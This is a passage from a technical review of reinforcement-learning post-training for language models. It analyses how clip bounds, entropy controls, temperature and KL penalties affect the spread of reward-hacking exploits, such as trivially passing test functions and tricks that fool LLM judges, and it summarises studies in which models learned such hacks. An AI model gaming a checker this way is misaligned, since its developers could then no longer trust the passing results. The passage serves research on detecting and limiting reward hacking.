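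Other comparisons are more favorable to clip-higher. In *BandPO*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained four models using GRPO with and without clip-higher, making four updates per batch. With clip-higher, average accuracy on three sets of competition problems was 2.1, 2.9 and 2.5 points higher for three of the models and 0.7 points lower for the fourth. *Learning on the Job* (2025) reports that raising the bound above 1.2 dramatically improved test accuracy, and that 1.32 did better than 1.28 in preliminary runs on programming-contest problems.

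Li, Wang and colleagues also measured which tokens were clipped when they trained a 3-billion-parameter model. Clip-higher cut the share of clipped tokens by about half. With or without clip-higher, upper-bound clipping of tokens with a probability below 0.2 made up about a fifth of all clipping. With symmetric bounds, that share rose to 60% in the first 50 steps. If the same holds in environments with loopholes, the upper bound restrains rare tokens most early in a run, when an exploit is still rare. In *Steering RL Training*, hacking took over after 80 to 100 steps.

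None of these experiments counted exploits. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) did, but it compared whole algorithms under an unreliable reward. In 2-billion-parameter models, GRPO resisted hacking far better than DAPO. With 8 billion parameters the two were comparable, and DAPO had the lowest hacking rate of all, at 45.5%. The paper attributes GRPO's resistance to normalising rewards within each group, but DAPO does the same, so this cannot explain the gap. Besides its higher upper clip bound, DAPO differs from GRPO in how it selects groups and averages over tokens, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the clip bound. If clip-higher favours hacking, other differences masked the effect in the larger model. A later section covers a study that raised ε_high specifically to get models to hack.

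### Bounds that depend on the token's probability

Li, Wang and colleagues take DAPO's argument further and reject fixed bounds altogether. With a bound of 1.2, a token at 0.08 can gain only 0.016. Letting it gain 0.4 would take an ε_high of about 5, which would be meaningless for a token at 0.8. Their method, BandPO, instead limits how far the whole next-token distribution may move and works out the largest ratio that this permits for each token. If δ is the permitted distance and $p$ the token's old probability, two ways of measuring distance give simple formulas for the upper bound:

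$$1+\frac{\delta}{p}\qquad\text{and}\qquad 1+\sqrt{\frac{\delta(1-p)}{p}}.$$

The first formula uses total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability, and the second uses the χ² divergence. At δ = 0.05, a token at 0.01 could grow sixfold in one batch under the first formula and 3.2-fold under the second. Most of the BandPO experiments used a version based on the KL divergence, which has no simple formula but lets the same token grow about 7.8-fold, from 0.01 to 0.078. BandPO is stricter than clip-higher for common tokens.

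With this method, upper-bound clipping of tokens with probability below 0.2 fell to nearly zero, and average accuracy was higher than with clip-higher on all four models. While an exploit token is rare, almost nothing limits its growth except the number and size of updates. If each of four passes over a batch raised its probability by 10%, it would reach 0.5 in about 11 batches, the same as with no clip.

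Qi and colleagues propose a similar rule to keep training stable. Their method blocks updates that move the distribution too far, and its simplest form considers only the absolute change in the sampled token's probability, as the rule in *Tmax* does. They point out that a rise from 0.0001 to 0.01 gives a ratio of 100 but moves very little probability. That is a good reason to ignore the rise if the concern is stability, but the same rise matters for an exploit because it determines how often the exploit is sampled in training. In a batch of 256 rollouts that all face the same choice, a token with probability 0.0001 has a 2.5% chance of appearing at least once, compared with 92% for a token at 0.01.

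Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), which Petrenko and colleagues include in their comparison, bounds the whole response rather than each token, limiting the geometric mean of the token ratios to about 1.0004. If the other tokens' probabilities barely change, the exploit token's probability can grow by 27% in a response of 600 tokens, close to the limit under clip-higher, but more than sevenfold in one of 5,000 tokens. Long reasoning would therefore let a single rare token's probability grow much more.

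### Bounds that depend on entropy

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Heterogeneous Adaptive Policy Optimization* (HAPO), found that even with clip-higher, tokens at uncertain positions still often hit the upper bound. HAPO raises the bound at the 20% of positions with the highest entropy. There ε_high is

$$0.28\,(1+\tilde h),$$

where $\tilde h$ is a normalised entropy between 0 and 1, so it can reach 0.56. At all other positions it stays at 0.28. This clipping rule alone raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average score on mathematics benchmarks from 47.0 to 48.0.

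Whether HAPO helps an exploit depends on the entropy at the exploit's first token. In the running example that entropy is only 0.056, so HAPO treats the position as confident and gives the token no extra room to rise. HAPO also lets tokens at confident positions fall further, to a ratio as low as 0.6, so a failed exploit would lose probability faster than under DAPO. If the exploit instead begins where many continuations are plausible, ε_high could be as high as 0.56. Five passes per batch, each raising the token's probability by 10%, would then count, and the token's climb would take 9 batches instead of 14.

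By the time the exploit token's probability reaches 0.2, the entropy at its position has risen from 0.056 to 0.5, which may well put that position in the top 20% by entropy. HAPO would then widen the bound while the token's probability is still rising.

ADAPO, a method from Petrenko and colleagues, adjusts the upper clip bound, ε_high, during training. It starts at DAPO's value of 0.28 and compares the model's current entropy with its initial entropy at each iteration. It raises ε_high by 5% if entropy is lower than it was initially and reduces it by 5% if entropy is higher, keeping the bound between 0.2 and 0.32. The controller acts quickly, taking three iterations to reach the maximum from 0.28 and seven to reach the minimum.

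For an exploit that gains 10% per pass, this means the climb takes 14 batches when entropy is low and up to 21 when ε_high is at its minimum. ADAPO loosens the bound when entropy falls, whatever the cause. If entropy falls because the model is converging on an exploit, the looser bound helps any rare alternative that earns a reward, including a second exploit. On a benchmark of tasks that use apps, ADAPO outperformed DAPO, but the best result came from an algorithm that makes only one update per batch, so clip bounds don't affect it.

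### Keeping the gradient

*MiniMax-M1* (2025), the report on a large reasoning model from the Chinese company MiniMax, found that GRPO was discarding tokens such as "However", "Wait" and "Recheck", which often mark a fork in the reasoning. These tokens were rare in the base model, so their ratios jumped after the first update and clipping excluded them from later ones. Raising the upper bound as in DAPO was less effective in this setup, which made 16 rounds of updates per batch. A slightly higher bound lets a rare token contribute to one or two more updates, but the token is still clipped in most of the 16.

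Their alternative, Clipped IS-weight Policy Optimization (CISPO), limits the weight of a token's gradient and never sets it to zero because of a high ratio:

$$\text{gradient}=\min(r,\,1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}})\cdot A\cdot\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta.$$

Under CISPO, a rewarded token whose probability ratio exceeds the upper bound still contributes its gradient, with a weight of $1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}}$. In a controlled comparison on a 32-billion-parameter model, CISPO matched DAPO's accuracy on AIME 2024 in half the training steps.

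An exploit token is also a fork, and CISPO treats it the same way. If all 16 updates in a batch include the exploit and each raises its probability by 10%, the probability grows by a factor of 1.1¹⁶ ≈ 4.6 per batch. Starting at 0.01, it reaches 0.046 after one batch and 0.21 after two, then passes 0.5 during the third.

| Clipping rule | Where the push stops for a token at 0.01 | Batches to reach 0.5 |
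|---|---|---|
| Symmetric, 1.2 | 0.012 | 21 |
| Clip-higher, 1.28 | 0.0128 | 14 |
| ADAPO | 0.012 to 0.0132 | 14 to 21 |
| HAPO, confident position | 0.0128 | 14 |
| HAPO, most uncertain position | 0.0156 | 9 |
| BandPO, KL version, δ = 0.05 | 0.078 | 5 |
| Absolute change of 0.1 | 0.11 | 5 |
| CISPO | no limit | 3 |

The table assumes that all 16 updates in each batch contain the exploit, that each update that isn't clipped raises the exploit token's probability by 10%, and that each position keeps its HAPO category throughout. With fewer updates per batch, the last three rows would move closer together, and with only one, every row would be 42.

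*When Importance Sampling Misallocates Credit* (2025) inverts the weight for rewarded responses, so the push on a token weakens as its probability rises. In the standard objective, the push grows with the token's ratio, and a token whose probability has risen by 20% gets a push 20% stronger than at the start. Inverting the weight reduces that push to 83% of its starting strength. The method still blocks further pushes on tokens that have risen too far. This would dampen an exploit's growth within a batch, but the ratio returns to 1 with the next batch, which restores the push to full strength.

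Qi and colleagues criticise CISPO because it keeps applying gradients however far the model has moved. When they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 problems it was known to be able to solve, CISPO's performance collapsed. But they traced such collapses mainly to updates that sharply lowered the probability of likely tokens in failed responses. These were at most 0.5% of updates, and blocking them was enough to stabilise training. They regard updates on rewarded responses as typically safe. A developer who tunes these limits only for stability therefore has little reason to restrain a rare token that earns a reward, whether it leads to a correct solution or an exploit.

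According to *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), MiniMax still used CISPO for its next generation of models, with an upper limit on the weight and a lower limit of zero.

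## Does keeping entropy high help exploits spread or hold them back?

Developers raise the upper clip bound mainly to keep entropy up. A model with high entropy samples more unlikely tokens, so it finds rare solutions and rare exploits sooner. High entropy also stops the model from settling completely on one behaviour, which could slow an exploit that is already common. In the running example, at the settings developers use, high entropy makes the model find exploits much sooner but barely slows the ones that are already common.

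### Entropy collapse

Policy entropy usually means the per-token entropy, $H(\pi)=-\sum_a \pi(a)\log\pi(a)$, averaged over the positions in sampled responses. Its exponential can be read as an effective number of equally likely choices per token.

During reinforcement learning, this average often falls quickly until the model is nearly deterministic, which researchers call entropy collapse. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter search agent whose entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 in 250 steps, a drop from about 1.21 effective choices per token to 1.07. The collapse reinforces itself because training raises the probability of tokens that worked, so the model samples fewer alternatives and finds fewer new successes to reinforce. Eventually the rollouts in a group look alike and earn the same reward, so their advantages are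 zero and learning stalls.

Repeated updates on each batch make entropy fall more steeply. In experiments by Petrenko and colleagues, a model trained using GRPO with two passes over each batch lost nearly 90% of its entropy. A model trained using a related method with only one update per batch lost considerably less. It still lost some, because the tokens a pretrained model is likely to produce tend to be the ones that earn rewards.

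Average entropy is a poor indicator of whether an exploit is spreading. In the running example, the entropy at the exploit token's position rises from 0.056 to 0.69 as the token's probability rises from 0.01 to 0.5. It falls back to 0.056 as the probability reaches 0.99. In a 600-token response, the peak adds only about 0.001 to the average, so an exploit can become dominant while average entropy is falling, steady or rising.

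### An entropy bonus is a pull towards the uniform distribution

An entropy bonus adds $\alpha H(\pi)$ to the training objective, where α is its weight. This has the same effect as a KL penalty whose reference model gives every token the same probability. With $N$ tokens in the vocabulary, that probability is $1/N$, and

$$\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\text{uniform})=\sum_a\pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{1/N}=\log N-H(\pi).$$

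Since $\log N$ is constant, raising the entropy by some amount lowers the divergence from uniform by the same amount.

An ordinary KL penalty pulls an exploit token back towards its original low probability. An entropy bonus pulls it towards the uniform distribution, which in the two-token example means 0.5. The bonus changes the exploit token's log-odds in proportion to

$$-\alpha\,p(1-p)\log\frac{p}{1-p},$$

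which is positive when $p$ is below 0.5 and negative above it. The bonus therefore helps the exploit until it accounts for half of the responses, and only then works against it.

An entropy bonus can help an exploit even before the model has sampled it. When every sample in a group fails, the reward has no effect, but a bonus computed from the full distribution still raises the exploit token's probability.

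With a real vocabulary, sampling from the uniform distribution produces noise. For 150,000 tokens, the uniform distribution's entropy, $\log N$, is 11.9, while a trained model's average entropy may be around 0.2. The entropy bonus raises every token whose probability is below $e^{-H}$. In the example, that includes every token except the honest one, and most of these tokens are neither exploits nor good solutions.

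### Finding the exploit

A modest increase in a rare token's probability greatly improves the odds of sampling it:

| Exploit probability | Chance in a group of 16 | Chance in a batch of 256 | Average number of groups until the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.16% | 2.5% | 625 |
| 0.001 | 1.6% | 23% | 63 |
| 0.01 | 15% | 92% | 7 |
| 0.05 | 56% | nearly 100% | 2 |

The table assumes that the model faces the same choice in every rollout. While the exploit is rare, a tenfold rise in its probability makes a group almost ten times as likely to contain it.

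A higher sampling temperature can produce such a rise without changing the model's weights. *Let it Calm* (2025) explains that temperature τ rescales the logits before the softmax. A value above 1 flattens the distribution. With two tokens, this divides the log-odds by τ. For a token with probability 0.001, a temperature of 1.5 changes the log-odds from −6.9 to −4.6, raising the probability to 0.01.

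NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* compared temperatures of 0.6 and 1.2. An exploit token with probability 0.01 at temperature 1 would have probability 0.0005 at 0.6 and 0.021 at 1.2. Its chance of appearing in a group of 16 samples would be 0.75% at 0.6 and 29% at 1.2.

Higher temperature makes mistakes more likely throughout a response, so both honest attempts and exploits fail more often. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) reports that average rewards early in training were about 3 to 4% worse at a temperature of 1.0 than at 0.85. A stray token can break a long correct program in many more places than it can break a `run_tests()` function that returns immediately. High temperature may therefore hurt honest solutions more than simple exploits, but this is a guess based on their lengths.

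The best evidence that an exploit's sampling rate matters comes from *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026), which changed the rate by fine-tuning. The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, using a language model rather than a program to judge the answers. Such judges sometimes accept a lone opening brace or the words "Thought process:" as a correct answer. The researchers first fine-tuned the model on its own correct answers, after replacing a share of them with 14 such tricks. Each trick made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples. They then ran GRPO for 300 steps with clip bounds of 0.2 and 0.28 and no KL penalty.

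For each trick they calculated its exposure, the number of rewarded responses to expect per step:

$$\text{exposure}=\text{rollouts per step}\times\text{frequency of the trick}\times\text{share the judge accepts}.$$

A trick counted as exploited once its share of evaluation answers had risen by at least 5 percentage points at two consecutive checks. At least one trick was exploited in 12 of the 36 main runs, and the first was always the one with the highest exposure. The number of training steps before that first exploitation was close to inversely proportional to the trick's exposure. The trend with the fine-tuning dose alone was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.056).

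The exploited tricks had appeared in between 234 and 804 rewarded responses before they met this definition. One rewarded response was therefore far from enough, and sampling a trick more often kept helping it take hold long after it first appeared. Without the added examples, the tricks appeared in only 19 of 174,760 responses, and none took hold within 300 steps.

If temperature works the same way, sampling at a temperature of 1.2 would roughly halve the time to onset for an exploit token with a probability of 0.01. But this relation may not hold for program-checked tasks. In Deng and colleagues' coding experiments, a higher initial hacking rate did not necessarily mean earlier onset.

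### When the exploit is already common

Once the exploit token's probability passes 0.5, an entropy bonus pushes it down. How far this holds the exploit back depends on whether honest attempts also earn the reward.

Suppose that they all fail, as in the running example. With groups of 16, the bonus balances the average push from the reward at these probabilities:

| Weight of the entropy bonus | Where the exploit token settles |
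|---|---|
| 1.3 | 0.9 |
| 0.81 | 0.99 |
| 0.56 | 0.999 |

At a weight of 0.01, the entropy bonus would balance the reward for the exploit only at log-odds of about 390, a probability indistinguishable from 1. A bonus large enough to hold the exploit's probability at 0.9 would also flatten the token probabilities in the rest of the response.

If honest attempts always pass too, the reward favours neither choice. All the advantages are zero, so even a small entropy bonus slowly moves the model towards an even split between honest attempts and exploits. High entropy can therefore preserve honest behaviour on problems the model can solve, but it does almost nothing on problems where only the exploit works.

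### Shut out or locked in

Entropy collapse can keep an exploit from spreading if the honest solution becomes dominant first. Suppose training lowers the exploit token's probability from 0.01 to 0.0001 before the exploit has earned many rewards. The chance that it appears in a batch of 256 rollouts drops from 92% to 2.5%. When it does appear, the other 15 rollouts in its group probably pass too, so it gets no advantage. Keeping entropy high prevents the exploit from becoming this rare, but the exploit still gets no advantage when the rest of its group passes.

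The second seems to matter a lot. Lyu and colleagues compared easy problems, which the model initially solved 76% of the time, with hard ones, which it solved 17% of the time. No trick took hold on the easy problems, even at an exposure of 9.4, but some took hold on the hard ones at exposures as low as 1.92. They attribute this difference to the advantage for an accepted trick, which was about 2.6 times larger on the hard problems.

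The same mechanism can keep an exploit in place. Once an exploit dominates and the honest token's probability has fallen to 0.0001, the model rarely samples an honest attempt. When an honest attempt does succeed, it gets the same reward as the exploits sampled with it, so training does not reinforce it. Restoring entropy would produce more honest attempts, but they would still get no more reward than the exploits.

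An alternative can replace a dominant exploit if the checker accepts it more often and the model still samples it. In four runs, Lyu and colleagues seeded two tricks, one more common and the other more often accepted. The more common trick took hold first every time. The more often accepted trick later replaced it in three runs, but in the fourth the model had stopped producing that alternative, and the more common trick stayed. By analogy, high entropy could let an honest solution replace an exploit that only sometimes passes.

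In *Countdown-Code* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model learned to hack through fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. It hacked 96.3% of the time when it always picked the most likely token and 85.0% of the time when it sampled at temperature 1. The paper interprets this difference as mode collapse around the hack, meaning that the model has concentrated on one stereotyped response. A 3-billion-parameter model that learned to hack through reinforcement learning alone showed little difference between the two sampling methods. These tests changed the temperature only after training, so they do not show whether a different training temperature would have prevented the hacking.

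### How clipping moves entropy

Rewarding a token that is already likely sharpens the distribution and lowers entropy. Rewarding a rare token flattens it and raises entropy. For failed responses the directions reverse. Under a simplifying independence assumption, Petrenko and colleagues derive

$$\Delta H\ \propto\ -\,\mathbb{E}\big[A\cdot L\cdot\pi\big],$$

where $A$ is a token's advantage and $L$ is its log-probability minus the average log-probability at that position. Entropy falls when rewards go mostly to likely tokens.

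Clipping changes which tokens' probabilities continue to move. Park and colleagues call it "clip-high" when a rewarded token reaches the upper bound and "clip-low" when a penalised token reaches the lower one. The similarly named "clip-higher" setting in DAPO raises the upper bound, which makes clip-high rarer.

They isolate the effect of clipping by imagining random rewards, which carry no information about the response. To first order the rewards then have no average effect on entropy. For the natural gradient, the change due to clipping is

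$$\Delta H\ \propto\ q_{\text{low}}\,(S_{\text{low}}-H)\;-\;q_{\text{high}}\,(S_{\text{high}}-H).$$

Here $q_{\text{low}}$ and $q_{\text{high}}$ are the probabilities of drawing a token that is past each bound. $S_{\text{low}}$ and $S_{\text{high}}$ are the average surprise, $-\log\pi$, of those tokens, and $H$ is the average surprise over all tokens. If the clipped tokens are rarer than usual, both brackets are positive. In that case, clip-low raises entropy because it stops rare tokens from becoming even less likely, while clip-high lowers entropy because it stops them from becoming more likely.

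The theorem assumes that one token holds nearly all the probability at each position, a condition Park and colleagues call a heavy head, because the clipped tokens are not the rarer ones in every distribution. For a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, their formula requires a leading token with a probability of at least about 0.987. The honest token in the running example, at 0.99, just meets this requirement. In a 3-billion-parameter model, they found a leading token above 0.99 at 63% of positions before training and 86% after 360 steps. When they started from random weights, where the distribution is close to uniform, clipping did not push entropy in either direction.

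Their experiments with random rewards on a 1.5-billion-parameter model matched the theory. Tightening the lower bound raised entropy, and tightening the upper bound lowered it. With both set at 0.2, the upper bound had the stronger effect and entropy fell. They saw the same fall in Qwen, Llama and Olmo models.

They also checked that the result holds with AdamW, which the theory doesn't cover. After one ordinary update on real mathematics rewards, they copied the model and the optimiser's state, then tried the second update with different clipping rules. Clip-low alone raised entropy by 0.0005, and clip-high alone lowered it by 0.0016.

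With real rewards throughout training, removing the upper clip bound again left entropy higher than normal clipping did, and removing the lower bound left it lower. But entropy still fell during the run without an upper bound, whereas it had risen in the equivalent run with random rewards. The real rewards were pushing entropy down, so removing the upper bound could only slow the fall.

Removing the upper bound also increased the range of problems the model could solve. Park and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model three times with each setting and tested it on four sets of mathematics problems. The share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 53.5% to 58.5%, while the average success rate barely changed, from 38.0% to 38.2%. A model that finds more solutions without becoming more accurate on average probably also finds more exploits in tasks that have them.

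### The starting distribution also matters

Entropy can change under random rewards even without clipping. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, worked out the second-order effect, which Park and colleagues' first-order analysis leaves out. Its direction depends on how skewed the distribution already is. For two tokens with probabilities $b$ and $1-b$, the expected change in entropy is negative when

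$$1+(1-2b)\log\frac{b}{1-b}$$

is positive, and positive when it is negative. The expression changes sign at about 0.176 and 0.824. Between those values random rewards lower entropy on average, and outside them they raise it.

When a token's probability is 0.5, entropy is at its maximum, so a random push in either direction lowers it. At 0.01, doubling the probability adds 0.042 to the entropy, while halving it removes only 0.025, so random pushes up and down raise entropy on average. The exploit token in the running example is easily rare enough for this to apply.

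When Chen and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on random rewards, entropy rose without clipping and fell steadily with a symmetric clip bound of 0.2. This agrees with Park and colleagues on the effect of clipping, even though clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens. Without clipping, however, a model's entropy can rise or fall depending on where it starts.

Neither set of random-reward experiments models an exploit, because an exploit earns its reward consistently. While an exploit is rare, rewarding it raises entropy at the position where it occurs, and a tight upper clip bound slows both the exploit's spread and the rise in entropy. Chen and colleagues warn against treating entropy as a cause of good or bad performance, since they saw performance improve both when entropy rose and when it fell.

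### What entropy controls achieve in practice

Verma tried several ways to stop entropy collapse in a search agent. The second and third versions used an entropy bonus, but no fixed weight worked. Small weights let entropy collapse as before, and large ones made it grow until the output was incoherent. The fourth version used clip-higher, which delayed the collapse but didn't prevent it. Verma warns that a short test can end before the collapse happens, making the problem seem solved.

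The fifth version added Clip-Cov, which blocks updates on the small fraction of tokens whose probability and advantage are both unusually high, as measured by their covariance. Entropy oscillated, then declined slowly from about 0.73 to 0.64 without collapsing. These are one practitioner's runs on a single agent, and other tasks gave less regular results. But the finding about clip-higher fits Park and colleagues' experiment, where entropy kept falling even with no upper clip bound.

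Other teams had more success with clip-higher. NVIDIA's researchers compared plain GRPO with three remedies: a small KL penalty, clip-higher, and an entropy bonus that switches on and off to hold entropy at a target. All three reduced entropy collapse somewhat. The adaptive bonus needed careful calibration, and the team chose clip-higher with the KL penalty. They also found that lowering ε_low from 0.2 to 0.1 raised entropy, as Park and colleagues' theory predicts, but worsened performance.

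In some of Petrenko and colleagues' runs, DAPO's entropy grew out of control. In another setting it collapsed at first, then rose rapidly once they corrected the rounding of log-probabilities and switched to a more precise number format. Entropy can therefore fall or rise under the same clip bounds, depending on the software.

They also propose a method called REPO, which changes each token's advantage according to how likely the token is. The version they tested, REPO-R, uses

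$$A'=A-\zeta\,|A|\,L,$$

where ζ is a strength that the method adjusts to keep entropy near its starting level, up to a maximum of 0.05. At that maximum, a rewarded exploit token at 0.01 gets a push 23% stronger than usual, and a failed one gets a penalty 23% weaker. At 0.99 the method weakens the reward's push by only 0.2%.

Most of these controls share that imbalance. In the two-token example, they do more for a rare exploit than they do against a common one:

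| Control | Exploit token at 0.01 | Exploit token at 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1.2 | sampled at 0.021 | sampled at 0.979 |
| Entropy bonus, weight 0.01 | grows about 1% faster | grows about 1% more slowly |
| Clip-higher | can reach 0.0128 before clipping, instead of 0.012 | no direct effect |
| REPO-R at maximum strength | push 23% stronger | push 0.2% weaker |
| Clip-Cov | not blocked | blocked only if its covariance is among the highest |

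These figures are derived. Only the entropy bonus has equal effects in the two columns. Clip-Cov does not act on the rare exploit because the exploit's below-average probability and above-average advantage make the covariance negative.

More entropy does not always mean more useful exploration. NVIDIA's researchers found that a temperature of 0.6 made early training unstable, while rewards at 1.2 started lower but later overtook those at 0.6. In *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*, training at 0.6 started with an entropy of only about 0.15 and favoured what the model already did. A temperature of 1.0 also discouraged exploration because the reward signal was weaker, and entropy rose steadily only at 0.85.

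The effects of preserving entropy also carry over to later training. Petrenko and colleagues trained models on either mathematics or tasks that use apps, then switched them to the other. Models whose entropy had collapsed under GRPO learned poorly in the second environment, while those trained with DAPO or REPO still explored. If the second environment contains a loophole, a model that still explores is also more likely to find it.

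### The missing measurement

No published experiment appears to vary an entropy bonus or the training temperature and count exploits of a reward checked by a program, though a few studies come close.

*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) tested training temperatures of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2 with a reward based on the model's own token entropy instead of on tests. At all three temperatures, the model hacked this reward by collapsing into short responses. The result is weak evidence about loopholes in a test suite, because the model has to find those first.

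*Entropy-Regularized Rank-Masked Policy Optimization for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning in Code Generation* (2026) tested three ceilings on entropy while training an 8-billion-parameter model to write code. With the highest ceiling, the model's success at solving problems within several attempts rose fastest at first, then fell quickly after its peak. The lowest ceiling slowed training. Hacking could cause such a decline, but so could ordinary instability. The comparison measured only performance, so it doesn't show whether hacking was involved.

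Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) argue in *Pessimism's Paradox* that low entropy makes hacking worse, but the differences in damage they measured probably have another cause. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses at three levels of caution, meaning how strongly the training held it to a reference model. They then continued training all three versions against a learned reward model. Their measure of hacking damage rose from 31 at the least cautious level to 43 and then 146, which they attribute to lower entropy in the more cautious models. However, all three models began the second stage with nearly the same entropy, between 0.81 and 0.82, and the most cautious one gained entropy during that stage.

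## In theory, how strong must a KL penalty be to hold an exploit down?

A KL penalty gets stronger as an exploit's probability rises above its value in the reference model. If training continues until reward and penalty balance, a short formula gives the exploit's final probability for any penalty coefficient β.

### Where reward and penalty balance

The formula comes from the older form of the objective, which uses the raw reward $r$ instead of GRPO's advantage:

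$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Suppose that a policy π maximises this, and that we move a tiny amount of probability from a response $y'$ to a response $y$. The average reward changes in proportion to $r(y)-r(y')$. The KL divergence changes in proportion to the difference between $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ at $y$ and at $y'$. At the maximum no such move helps, so the quantity

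$$r(y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

must be the same for every response. Solving for π gives

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret KL-penalized training as a Bayesian update. The reference model is the prior, the reward is the evidence, and a smaller β gives the evidence more weight. When the reward is 0 or 1, the update multiplies the probability of each passing response by $e^{1/\beta}$ relative to the failing ones. That factor is 2.7 at β = 1 and about 72 billion at β = 0.04, the value used in *DeepSeekMath*.

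The probabilities of any two passing responses to a prompt are multiplied by the same factor, so their ratio stays as it was in the reference model. An exploit therefore keeps the same share of the passing responses, whatever β is. As β approaches zero, the optimum approaches the reference model with all failing responses removed, which Dymetman (2026) calls the filtered model in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*.

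When β is exactly zero, the objective no longer favours any particular mix of passing responses. A model that only exploits the checker scores as well as one that solves every problem honestly, so the final mix depends on the course of training.

### Two prompts with the same exploit

Suppose on one prompt the reference model solves the problem honestly with probability 0.05 and exploits the checker with probability 0.01. Exploits then make up one sixth (0.01/0.06) of the rewarded responses. Lowering β makes more responses pass, but one in six passing responses is still an exploit.

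On another prompt, honest success is impossible, as in the running example. The exploit's final probability is then

$$p^*=\frac{0.01\,e^{1/\beta}}{0.99+0.01\,e^{1/\beta}},$$

which equals one half when $e^{1/\beta}=99$. The exploit therefore ends up in most responses once β falls below $1/\ln 99\approx0.22$.

| β | Final probability, honest solutions at 0.05 | Final probability, no honest solutions | Batches to reach one half, no honest solutions |
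|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 2.7% | never |
| 0.3 | 11% | 22% | never |
| 0.2 | 15% | 60% | 130 |
| 0.1 | 17% | 99.6% | 64 |
| 0.04 | 17% | nearly 100% | 53 |
| 0.02 | 17% | nearly 100% | 50 |
| 0.001 | 17% | nearly 100% | 48 |

The last column uses the natural gradient and the illustrative growth rate of 10% per batch, which gives 48 batches without a penalty. The penalty reduces each rise in the exploit's log-odds by a fraction equal to β times the total rise so far. It therefore has no effect on the first step away from the reference model and little effect while the exploit is still rare.

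In this example, β values between 0.001 and 0.02 delay the exploit by at most two batches, and 0.04 delays it by five. On prompts where only the exploit works, penalties of this size cannot prevent it from taking over, because the reward rises by more than the penalty. Moving from a 1% exploit rate to 100% raises the average reward by 0.99. It also adds $\ln 100\approx4.6$ to the KL divergence, which increases the penalty by only 0.18 at β = 0.04.

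A rarer exploit is only slightly easier to hold down. The threshold is about 0.14 at Qwen3-4B's starting rate of 0.09% on the LeetCode tasks, and it is still 0.07 for an exploit with a probability of one in a million. A penalty of 0.04 could keep an exploit below one half only if its reference probability were under about one in 72 billion, and the model would almost certainly never sample one that rare.

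### The same threshold applies to honest solutions

The same formula applies to a correct solution with a reference probability of 0.01 and no competing exploit, so a penalty above 0.22 also keeps that solution's probability below one half. On a problem the reference model solves half the time, the trained model can still reach a success rate of 97% at β = 0.3, while the exploit in the running example stops at 22%. A penalty strong enough to control the exploit therefore limits progress mainly on hard problems.

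Dymetman suggests choosing a target pass rate and working out β from it. If the reference model passes with probability $A$ and the target is μ, then

$$\frac{1}{\beta}=\log\frac{\mu}{1-\mu}+\log\frac{1-A}{A}.$$

A target pass rate of 90% requires a β of 0.23 if the model starts at 10%, and 0.45 if it starts at 50%. Using one β for a whole dataset therefore sets different targets for prompts with different starting pass rates. Choosing the target directly would be easier to interpret, but exploits would still count as successes in the pass rate.

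Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove a more general limit in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*. Suppose two worlds have the same checker, but the correct responses in each are the exploits in the other. The checker gives the same rewards in both, so the training record is the same, and an update that makes exploits rarer in one world makes correct answers rarer in the other. Therefore, no method that relies only on the model and the checker's verdicts, including any KL penalty, can guarantee fewer exploits without losing correct answers. They propose adding information by auditing some of the accepted responses for correctness.

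The proof rules out a universal guarantee, but a penalty can still help in a particular environment if the reference model's mix of passing responses is better than the mix training would otherwise produce.

### GRPO weakens the penalty

The standard deviation in GRPO's advantage formula is about $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ at a pass rate of $p$. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, shows that dividing by it has the same effect on the optimum as keeping the raw reward and replacing β with

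$$\beta\sqrt{p(1-p)}.$$

At a pass rate of 0.01 the penalty has a tenth of its nominal strength, and at 0.5 it has half. With large groups and small steps, the threshold for the running example doubles to $2/\ln 99\approx0.44$. If the penalty is below about 0.40, the exploit's probability rises almost to 1 instead of settling at an intermediate level. As the exploit becomes dominant, the standard deviation shrinks again, and so does the effective penalty.

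GRPO's way of estimating the KL divergence weakens the penalty further. On fresh rollouts the estimate has the right average value, but training follows its gradient, which differs from the gradient of the KL divergence. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) also points out this bias. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, derive the consequences. On fresh rollouts, the pull on a token is proportional to

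$$1-\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi}\quad\text{instead of}\quad\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}.$$

When an exploit's probability has climbed from 0.01 to 0.5, the KL penalty's gradient has a weight of 0.98β in GRPO, and 3.9β when the log-ratio is subtracted from the reward. GRPO's weight stays below β however far the exploit climbs. At a probability of 0.5, the exploit's normalised advantage is +1, so GRPO's penalty balances the reward when 0.98β = 1, which means β must be about 1.02.

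| Version of the penalty | β below which the exploit passes one half |
|---|---|
| Raw reward, exact KL divergence | 0.22 |
| Normalised advantages, exact KL divergence | 0.44 |
| Normalised advantages, GRPO's estimate | 1.02 |

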